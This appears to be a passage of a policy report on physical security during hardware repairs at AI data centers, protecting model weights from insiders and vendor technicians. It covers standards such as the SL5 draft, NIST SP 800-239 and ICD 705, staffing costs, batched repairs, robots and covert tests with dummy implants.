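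A few AI data centers handle classified information and must follow much stricter rules. For intelligence material, the main standard is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which covers walls, locks, alarms and electronic emissions. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if classified material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is in approved containers. A fast response helps against a burglar, but an authorized technician can leave a device in a rack without setting off an alarm. Controls on the technician's tools have to come from the maintenance rules for classified systems.

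### The SL5 draft and the controls it borrows

The SL5 draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, is the most demanding of the AI-specific documents. It was written by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together security staff from AI developers, data center companies and government. The draft is an overlay, meaning a set of changes and additions to NIST's catalog of security controls. It covers 10 of the catalog's 20 control families and leaves out maintenance and media protection (drives and other storage).

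Thiergart and colleagues limited the current draft to measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as construction and chip design. They plan to base the complete version on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's rules for cloud systems with secret information, which incorporates FedRAMP High. This would presumably add the 12 maintenance controls of Class D, but for now the draft only refers developers to them.

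The draft also has only three physical controls, which cover escorts, double-door entrances and electronic emissions. It omits NIST's controls on deliveries and removals (PE-16) and on exit checks (PE-3(2)), so those too would have to come from elsewhere.

The task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. A site can write a tool-counting procedure in a few weeks, so the draft can reasonably leave that out. But some maintenance measures take much longer than six months. An operator needs to negotiate repair rights and drive retention before it buys the servers, and it needs floor space for a quarantine room and an outgoing cage. The draft's guidance on purchase contracts covers chip security features and shielded racks, but not who may repair the hardware or keep failed parts. The next version should add both.

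Several of the draft's rules would affect repairs in ways that it doesn't address:

- **Diagnostic software.** Only tested and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave, the isolated network that holds the protected models. A vendor's secret test program would presumably have to pass the site's own testing first, and the draft contains no exception for repairs.
- **Cameras.** The draft bans wireless and conferencing devices from Red Zones and names cameras and microphones as examples. It is unclear whether this would also rule out a fiber inspection scope, a camera worn by an escort, or photographs of an open tray.
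- **Drives that are supposed to leave.** The draft limits how fast data can leave an enclave over the network. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

The rule on drives creates the biggest problem. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that developers could train a model across several sites by carrying updates between them on drives every day. Guards would then routinely see people leave with large drives and would have to tell approved drives from stolen ones. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" but lists none. The task force could build on FedRAMP's *Media Protection (MP)*, which contains 20 controls and enhancements from the NIST family that covers this subject. Until the task force adds specific safeguards, a site can apply the same exit checks and proof of receipt to drives as to failed parts.

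Certification is another weak point. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify an SL5 facility, whereas a government official accredits a classified room. The company's certifier may be under pressure to keep the cluster running. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as an open question.

Version 0.1 appears to be the latest public text as of early December 2026, though work continues. The program of a July workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists a talk by the task force's Luis Cosio about AI705, an overlay on ICD 705 for AI data centers. The talk's title refers to secure work areas and emissions, which suggests that maintenance is not the focus. The Institute for Security and Technology, the organization behind the project, acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practices at AI developers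 do not reach SL5.

### NIST's draft and the part still to come

NIST's draft for AI data centers, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), covers only the computing environment: the servers, storage, networks and software that run AI workloads. It leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to a "correlative initiative".

Under this division, two documents each cover part of a repair visit. Guo and Tomlinson treat frequent hardware failures as a reliability problem, and recommend spare hardware, checkpoints and software that works around a broken server. They don't cover what happens when someone comes to replace the server. They also discuss insiders, altered hardware and attacks through the BMC, but they propose no rules for tools, escorts or spare parts.

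They recommend that a person approve actions with serious consequences, such as releasing a model. This recommendation could easily extend to returning a repaired server to a cluster that holds model weights.

The draft, whose public comment period ended on September 25, is voluntary for private companies. But *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley, says the final version could be included in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. Operators that sell to the government may therefore have to follow it eventually.

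The companion effort is at an earlier stage, and no draft appears to be public yet. Tomlinson presented a framework for an AI data center security standard at the July workshop and chaired a session on construction and physical security. Other sessions covered personnel and the supply chain. NIST organized the workshop with the Pentagon's high-performance computing program. IAPS had recommended a similar partnership, in which NIST would write a dedicated standard with defense and intelligence agencies and industry.

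### RAND's SL3 standard and other new documents

RAND is working on a standard for SL3, the first of its levels to take insiders into account. RAND's Jair Aguirre gave a talk on it at the same workshop, but the text doesn't appear to be public.

This standard could matter to many developers sooner than the SL5 draft. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might adopt RAND's SL3 goals as a minimum, with stricter security for more dangerous models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the example for a hypothetical company and drew mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

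A company that copied this wording would still have to decide how SL3 applies to a vendor's laptop. In RAND's 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues ban laptops near protected systems only from SL4 upward. A detailed SL3 standard would be most useful if it specified which outside equipment a site may connect and under what conditions.

The European standards body ETSI published requirements for AI computing platforms, TS 104 033, in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), they include secure startup, protected logs, and decryption that works only on particular hardware. These would limit the damage from a stolen drive or a tampered server. The article lists only technical categories, none of which deals with people who repair equipment by hand.

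The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* is a shorter document that sets out 12 principles for physical security, such as giving people only the access they need and using several layers of protection. It has no rule on tools, vendor equipment or spare parts, although the association promises more detailed guidance.

Two of the association's principles affect repairs. The first, "proportionate security friction", means that controls should slow people down only as much as the risk requires. This is sensible, but an operator could use it to justify skipping any check that delays a technician. The second is to use fewer vendors and brands to simplify maintenance, whereas the SL5 draft recommends a diverse set of suppliers. An operator can partly follow both recommendations by admitting only a few vendors to the hall and buying simple parts, such as cables, from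 several sources.

### What companies disclose

Large cloud companies publish general descriptions of their physical security. Microsoft describes metal detectors at the entrance and exit of its server floors, cameras at the front and back of every rack, and a rule that only approved devices may enter. Amazon Web Services says it keeps storage media that held customer data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. Google says it uses bar codes to track equipment from purchase to destruction. Lambda and Apple, as described earlier, also publish some details about who does maintenance and how they check hardware.

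AI developers generally publish less about server halls, partly because many of them rent their servers. Their safety frameworks tend to set a goal and name a few technical measures. METR's example includes encrypting model weights. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Thiergart and colleagues caution that this doesn't imply endorsement of everything in the draft. It also isn't evidence that either company follows the draft.

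A company that publishes nothing about vendor laptops may still have strict rules for them. It has good reason to keep the details private, because publishing them could help someone plan an on-site attack. Customers with enough bargaining power can ask to see the procedures under a confidentiality agreement.

A published rule is only weak evidence that the control works, as Microsoft's digital escorts showed. A Type 2 SOC 2 report is stronger evidence, because an auditor checks whether staff followed the stated controls over several months. The auditor might confirm that every vendor in a sample had an escort, but wouldn't normally test whether the escort could spot an implant. Only covert tests would show that, and companies rarely publish the results, so outsiders can compare operators' promises much more easily than their performance.

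### Do AI data centers need their own maintenance rules?

Some security specialists would argue that the existing controls are enough if operators apply them. NIST's catalog contains rules for inspecting tools, monitoring powerful diagnostic programs, escorting vendors and checking parts. Many of the gaps in FedRAMP come from which NIST controls it selects for each class, and an operator is free to adopt the rest.

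The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveys widely used standards, including NIST's catalog, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and finds them effective in the settings they were designed for. Its list of gaps for AI training includes baseboard management controllers, firmware and checkpoints, but not maintenance tools or repair visits.

The argument for separate rules for AI data centers is based on the number of repairs and the power of vendors. NIST's controls are the same for an office server room with one vendor visit a month and a cluster with 11 GPU replacements a day. They include no guidance on how the larger site can apply them at that pace, or how it can prevent exemptions from being approved without real review.

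Vendors are a harder problem because they can refuse to use an inspected laptop even when a control requires one. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that AI hardware comes from relatively few suppliers, which weakens buyers in negotiations. A single operator that insists on issued laptops may face a refusal or a long delay. If every large buyer cited the same standard, vendors would have more reason to adapt their software and warranty terms. A proposal published by IFP for a national effort to reach SL5 lists facility and personnel security among the areas that need government support.

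A completely new set of controls would take years to write, and auditors would have to learn it. It would also repeat much of what NIST already has. The better option is an overlay that keeps the existing controls and fills in the details they leave open. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends the same approach in general, starting from NIST's high-impact baseline. For maintenance, the overlay might look like this:

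| Existing control | What the operator decides today | What an AI overlay could require |
|---|---|---|
| MA-2, controlled maintenance | Contents of the repair record | Tray, people, tools, laptop, passwords, and the serial numbers of parts in and out |
| MA-2(2), automated records | Which software to use | Software that keeps a ticket open until tools and parts match |
| MA-3(3), removal of maintenance equipment | Who may grant an exemption | Approval from outside the repair team, and a monthly count of exemptions |
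| MA-5(1), people without appropriate access | Safeguards when staff can't clear storage | Locked covers over neighboring trays and their ports |
| MA-6, timely maintenance | Deadline for obtaining spares | A deadline that includes time for inspection |
| SR-10, inspection | Which parts to inspect, and when | Every tray before installation and after anyone opens it |

The overlay should also include standard contract terms on issued laptops, failed parts and repairs by the operator's own staff. These terms would reduce vendor dependence more than another technical control would.

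Covert tests could show which side is right. Suppose testers posing as technicians repeatedly leave dummy devices at a site with a Class D authorization. If investigators find that staff skipped required checks, the operator mainly needs to apply the existing rules better. If staff followed every rule and the devices still got in, the rules need to change.

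## Can repairs be organized so that fewer people and objects enter?

A site can reduce the number of visits or make each one simpler. Estimating what it would take to fully control every visit helps the site judge whether either change is worthwhile.

### The price of checking everything

The table uses the 25 daily jobs assumed earlier for a 100,000-GPU cluster and assumes that a vendor does the 11 GPU replacements among them. The time for counting tools comes from the surgical trial described earlier. The other times are assumptions.

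| Task | Times per day | Staff minutes each | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the vendor's identity and equipment list | 11 | 30 | 5.5 |
| Escort the vendor | 11 | 120 | 22 |
| Count tools | 25 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Issue, wipe and check a laptop | 25 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Inspect a new tray | 11 | 90 | 16.5 |
| Clear and pack a failed tray | 11 | 60 | 11 |
| Recheck an opened server | 12.5 | 30 | 6.3 |
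| Complete and review the log | 25 | 10 | 4.2 |
| **Total** | | | **75** |

That is about 27,400 hours a year, or the work of 16 full-time employees who each work 220 eight-hour days. If every task took twice as long, the site would need 31. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that found AI data centers typically employ 15 to 300 people. Sixteen more would roughly double the staff at the smallest sites but add only about 5% at the largest. A cluster of this size would presumably resemble the largest sites.

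The staff would cost little compared with the hardware. Jacobs reports in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* that a guard costs around $150,000 a year with benefits and shifts, so 16 people at that rate would cost $2.4 million. If an hour of GPU time is worth $2, that is as much as leaving 137 GPUs, or 0.14% of the cluster, idle all year. Skilled hardware engineers earn more than guards, but even at twice the price this is affordable.

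Finding the people is harder. Under the strict reading of the SL5 draft, two weight custodians would attend every vendor visit, and a second employee would watch each of the other 14 jobs. If those 14 jobs take an hour each, escorting and watching would take 58 hours a day. That would require 12 full-time people with the highest level of vetting, and few companies have that many to spare.

The checks also delay repairs slightly. A vendor's visit would take about an hour and a half longer, mostly because of the identity check and the recheck afterwards. Inspecting the new tray adds no delay, because staff do it before anyone needs the tray. The average number of idle trays equals the number of failures per day multiplied by the days each one waits. Even if all 25 jobs took an hour and a half longer, the delay would idle fewer than two trays on average.

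Requiring a day's notice for vendor visits keeps more hardware out of use: 11 trays, or 44 GPUs. But replacements are already slow. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) assumed that recovering from a hardware failure takes three to five days, and thought this might be too optimistic for hardware in high demand.

An operator can therefore afford full control if it can find the staff. Security is the better reason to let fewer people and objects in, because no check works every time and each of the 4,000 vendor visits a year gives an attacker a chance.

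### Leaving failed hardware in place

Repeat visits to the same server are the easiest to avoid. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes software that uses test results, the machine's layout and a record of earlier repair attempts to determine the technician's next step. A machine with eight GPUs has more than 100 replaceable units, so a good diagnosis reduces visits and lets the storekeeper issue one part instead of several.

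Some failures don't require anyone to enter the hall. Cloud companies normally shut down a faulty server until a technician has repaired it. *Hyrax*, by Lyu, You and colleagues, proposes keeping it in use without the broken component. Microsoft's *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* reports a 60% reduction in server repairs.

That figure is for cloud servers, and a GPU cluster would probably save less. A cloud server with a dead memory module can keep running with fewer customers, but a training job needs many identical GPUs working in step. Hong and colleagues warn that a single failed link or GPU memory module can take a significant part of a GPU cluster offline. The operator would usually turn off the whole tray and use a spare.

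*AIReSim* (2026), which simulates repairs in AI clusters, divides spare servers into two groups. Warm standbys are reserved for the training job and can take over immediately. Servers in the spare pool run other jobs until the training job needs them. If both groups run out, training stops until repaired servers come back.

Buying spares just to avoid checking technicians is not worth the cost. An operator that never repaired anything would run through its spares quickly. At the 4% yearly GPU failure rate used earlier, about 15% of the trays would have failed after one year and more than a quarter after two. Even with repairs, Cui and colleagues project that large systems would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than the work requires. An extra 5% would be 5,000 GPUs, worth $88 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour, or about 36 times the cost of the 16 staff.

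*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes Microsoft's Natick experiment, in which servers ran without repairs for two years in a sealed underwater capsule. Less than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft attributed the result to the nitrogen atmosphere and to the absence of people, who bump into equipment and pull cables. AI clusters use much hotter and denser hardware, so they are unlikely to match that rate. But the experiment suggests that fewer visits would also mean somewhat fewer failures.

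### Repairing in batches

A less expensive option is to leave failed trays in the rack for a few days and replace them all in one visit. If λ trays fail each day and technicians come every T days, a failed tray waits T/2 days on average, because some fail just after a visit and others just before the next:

**average number of idle trays = λ × T ÷ 2**

The table shows the result for the 11 daily GPU replacements and for a pessimistic case in which all 25 daily jobs put a tray out of use. Each tray has four GPUs.

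| Time between visits | Idle at 11 trays per day | Idle at 25 trays per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.5 trays, 22 GPUs (0.02%) | 12.5 trays, 50 GPUs (0.05%) |
| 7 days | 38.5 trays, 154 GPUs (0.15%) | 87.5 trays, 350 GPUs (0.35%) |
| 30 days | 165 trays, 660 GPUs (0.66%) | 375 trays, 1,500 GPUs (1.5%) |

These figures are averages, but the spares have to cover the peak. In the pessimistic case, about 175 trays would be waiting just before a weekly visit, and ordinary variation could occasionally push the number past 200.

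Weekly visits would cut entries by vendor staff from 4,000 a year to 260. At 11 failures a day, 77 trays would be waiting each week, and five technicians could swap them all in one day if each swap takes 30 minutes.

Weekly repair visits would cut escorting and identity checks by about 22 hours a day. That time is worth roughly $700,000 a year, less than the $2.7 million value of the 154 GPUs that would sit idle. But this compares weekly visits with immediate repair, which few sites achieve. Under a weekly schedule, trays wait 3.5 days on average, which is within the range that Arfeen and colleagues assumed for ordinary hardware recovery. A site that already takes that long would lose very little by switching to weekly visits.

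Batching repairs into one visit makes it easier to prepare. The operator can bring in its best hardware engineers as escorts and have every tray inspected and ready. But an attacker knows the date, and escorts get tired as each technician handles about 15 trays in a day. The site can make visits less predictable by varying the day and assigning technicians to racks at random only that morning.

### When one failed tray stops a rack

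A failed tray often idles many more GPUs than its own, which the percentages above don't take into account. Large training jobs use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across a group of closely connected GPUs. If one GPU in the group fails, the rest can't continue as before. Arfeen and colleagues calculated that with groups of 64, the failure of 0.1% of GPUs would leave only 94% of a 32,000-GPU cluster usable.

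In the worst case, each failed tray would stop its whole rack of 18 trays. The 87.5 trays idle under weekly visits would be spread over about 85 racks, so 6% of the cluster would be idle instead of 0.35%. At 11 failures a day, the idle share would be 2.7%. Batching repairs would then be far too expensive for most developers.

Operators can reduce entries by keeping spare trays in each rack, so that failed trays can wait for a weekly repair visit. A group of 64 GPUs needs only 16 of the 18 trays in a GB300 rack, which leaves two spares. Fewer than one rack in 1,000 would lose three trays in a week. The operator gives up 11% of its GPUs for the main job, although the spares can run smaller jobs until they are needed.

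The other way is to let a damaged group continue with fewer GPUs, such as 62 instead of 64. Arfeen and colleagues designed software that does this. In their simulations, training slowed by only 3% even with very many failures, and by less than 1% if the rack could supply extra power to the remaining GPUs. An operator that wants infrequent visits should therefore discuss them with the engineers who write its training software, because they can do more than its security staff to make infrequent visits practical.

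### A workshop outside the hall

A site that replaces whole trays can do repairs away from its running servers. An employee swaps out the failed tray in the hall, and staff remove its drives and clear its memory. A vendor's technician then opens it in a workshop elsewhere in the building. The technician never comes near the model weights and can use a test bench that isn't connected to the cluster.

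Replacing whole trays normally sends many working GPUs back to the vendor. With an on-site workshop, only the failed board has to leave. If each repair takes four hours, 11 trays a day would need two benches around the clock, or six in a single shift. The site also needs enough spare trays to replace those being repaired, and a warranty that lets its employees remove trays and the vendor repair them on site.

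A technician could still hide an implant in a tray being repaired in the workshop. Someone alone at a bench for four hours has a better opportunity to do this than someone working in a rack under watch, and an employee will later carry the tray into the hall. The bench therefore needs cameras, the technician needs an escort, and every repaired tray should go through the same inspection as a new one.

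Newer hardware should make this arrangement easier. NVIDIA says the compute trays in its Vera Rubin racks have no internal cables, hoses or fans, which cuts assembly from nearly two hours to five minutes, or to one minute according to another NVIDIA page. These are assembly times, so they don't show how long a repair takes. StorageReview says the trays connect automatically when slid into the rack, leaving only two coolant hoses to attach.

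Having fewer loose parts also makes inspection easier, because an added cable would stand out in a photograph of a tray that normally has none. The racks' switch trays can be replaced while the rest of the rack keeps running. This saves computing time but requires someone to work beside live equipment, so a site with strict rules may prefer to wait until the rack is idle.

### Tools that stay inside

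Keeping tools, laptops and testers in the hall, as recommended earlier, also reduces traffic at the door. With 25 jobs a day and 30 items per job, items kept elsewhere would pass through the doorway 1,500 times a day, counting both directions. Storing them in the hall would cut this almost to zero, leaving mainly trays, cables and other parts to check.

Some equipment still has to leave because light meters need calibration and test instruments need software updates. The site can calibrate the meters in the workshop, or keep two sets and exchange them once a year. Equipment that comes back from an outside laboratory needs the same inspection as a new purchase.

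The workshop is the next best choice after permanent kits for a large operator that can negotiate the warranty terms it needs. Batching repairs suits sites that can tolerate some idle hardware, and it works well with a workshop because employees can collect a week's failed trays in one round.

### Robots

Replacing technicians with machines would reduce traffic further. In 2024, Hong and colleagues at Microsoft proposed "self-maintaining systems," in which software schedules and carries out physical repairs. They adapted the levels used for self-driving cars:

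- At Level 0, people do everything.
- At Level 1, technicians operate automated devices.
- At Level 2, machines do particular tasks under supervision or remote control.
- At Level 3, machines complete whole tasks with little supervision.
- At Level 4, machines do every repair and nobody needs to be in the hall.

The researchers' prototypes handled optical links. One robot used cameras to find its way through cables and pull out a transceiver. Another separated the transceiver from its fiber, cleaned both and put them back together. The process took a few minutes, but the robot inspected eight fiber cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If it couldn't get a connector clean, it signaled for human help. The robots didn't lay new fiber, and the researchers expected a fully automated data center to be many years away.

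Meta has since moved to trials in working data centers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes two-armed robots from Watney Robotics that have worked on cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that turns servers off and on, and ABB machines in Ohio that reseat components.

The robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. One Meta worker thought a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs. However, tbreak reports that Meta has not confirmed this estimate or announced a timetable for wider use. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 racks. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

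Robots may be more useful in a workshop, where the tray lies on a bench and nothing is running next to it. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* describes robots that NVIDIA and Foxconn trained to assemble GB300 test trays. The robots installed a power bar correctly more than 95% of the time, against a target of 99.5%, and plugged in connectors with 90% to 95% success. If each of five steps succeeded 95% of the time, only about 77% of trays would be assembled correctly on the first try. The technology isn't ready for mass use, but people in a repair workshop could correct the robots' mistakes.

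Robots could make repairs much more easily if the hardware were designed for them. Data centers in orbit would need such hardware, and *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a simple mechanism, like the one in a tape library, that would remove a failed cartridge, put it in a quarantine container and insert a new one. A similar machine in a server hall would also be easier to secure than a mobile robot with two arms, since it could only move cartridges between fixed positions.

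Patrol robots are already in commercial use. Novva Data Centers in Utah uses Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots to check equipment and look for overheating, according to Jacobs. These robots can replace some inspection rounds, but they don't repair servers.

Every repair robot is also a new piece of vendor equipment, with cameras, a computer and software that needs updates, and its maker will want to send its own technicians. If a site had 20 robots and each needed one vendor visit a month, there would be 240 visits a year, far fewer than 4,000. But someone who took control of a robot could handle equipment in the hall at any hour. The site should treat robots as maintenance tools by keeping them inside, testing updates before installing them, recording every movement and having the vendor repair them in the workshop. A robot that depends on a wireless connection would also conflict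 with the SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices.

### RAND's design for a nearly empty data center

It is easier to keep people out of a building designed to run without them. In March 2026, RAND's Steve Comer and the consultant William Young described in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* how they designed a data center to resist a hostile state. They first defined the losses to prevent, then removed every step and feature the site could do without. Their design has custom hardware, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site.

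They also accepted delays and interruptions in service. This makes the restrictions on people and parts practical, because a site that doesn't have to run constantly can leave a failed server alone until the next planned visit. Comer and Young argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside." That seems too pessimistic about stopping ordinary thieves and careless workers, but it is more convincing for an attacker who can spend $1 billion.

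In August, RAND published its strategy for secure inference data centers, the SL5 sites for running trained models mentioned earlier. The strategy divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. For the most critical components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that a design behaves as specified. RAND recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes.

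RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training would be especially difficult, because developers change their software constantly and one job may need the whole cluster. A site that only runs models can keep many separate copies of a model, so one broken rack doesn't have to stop the others. Developers could therefore run their most sensitive models at such a site long before they could train one under the same restrictions.

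### Stricter rules for some racks

Most data centers will keep some general-purpose equipment, so they can save effort by applying the strictest controls only where there is something valuable to protect. This doesn't help inside a large training cluster, because every rack holds part of the model. But at a mixed site, if a fifth of the racks held protected weights and failures were evenly spread, only about two of the 11 daily vendor visits would need full control, and the site could assign its best escorts to them.

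Storage servers with model checkpoints belong in the strictest zone, since a few of their drives can hold an entire model. Cooling and power equipment should be outside that zone where possible, so that plumbers and electricians have no reason to enter.

A zone needs walls as well as locked racks, because a locked rack does little against someone who can work beside it every week. Lawfare points out that in shared data centers, where several companies rent space, short-term contractors often swap servers. A developer could be training a model inches from a Chinese tenant's equipment.

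Spare servers can also undermine the zones. If software assigns a protected job to a spare in the general area, it sends the weights to a room with weaker controls, even though nobody has moved a machine. Each zone therefore needs its own pool of spares, and the software should block protected jobs from running outside their zone.

### Emergency repairs

Very few GPU failures are emergencies, because a spare can take over. The urgent cases are usually coolant leaks, electrical faults, or the loss of equipment that many racks share. Firefighters and medics must be able to enter immediately, and nobody should ask them to list their tools.

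For other urgent work, the site should decide in advance who may declare an emergency and which checks they may skip. The person who declares it shouldn't do the repair. Beforehand, staff can store emergency kits and common cooling parts in the hall and vet a few contractors who are always on call. During the work, software can cut nearby servers' access to storage keys and weights, if this doesn't slow the response.

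After an emergency, the affected racks need the checks that staff skipped. At 30 minutes per tray, rechecking one rack of 18 trays would take nine hours, and rechecking a row of 20 racks where firefighters had worked would take 180 hours. The operator will be tempted to skip the rechecks, so the emergency plan should state which racks stay out of service and for how long.

An attacker could also cause an emergency on purpose, for example by loosening a coolant hose shortly before an accomplice arrives to fix it. A manager outside the repair team should therefore review every emergency entry within a day. If a site has an emergency entry every week, its normal process is probably too slow and staff are declaring emergencies to get around it.

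### Planting harmless objects

The tests with a fake vendor technician, described earlier, show whether an escort notices someone planting a device. A site can also hide dummy devices and see whether staff find them later. The dummies should look like real implants but contain no working electronics, so they can't leak data or damage a server. They could be an extra cable, a small box behind a rack or a USB stick left in a port.

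A security manager outside the repair team keeps a list of where each object is and when it has to come out. Testers also need a way to prove who they are. An escort who catches someone with a device should still call security, because a real attacker may claim to be taking part in a test.

The site should record how long each object stays hidden, as well as whether anyone finds it. Suppose staff inspect the racks weekly, as RAND suggests for SL5. If each inspection has a 50% chance of finding an object, only 6% of the objects will still be hidden after four weeks. If the chance is 20%, 41% will still be hidden, and a real device could send out a great deal of data in that time. These figures assume that each inspection is independent, but an object that one inspector overlooks may be hard for everyone to see.

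Even if staff find all 30 objects in a series of tests, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Five tests a month would give 60 results a year and affect fewer than 1% of the cluster's 9,125 jobs. The operator could then compare daily visits with weekly batches, or one zone with another, and change the arrangement that lets more objects through.
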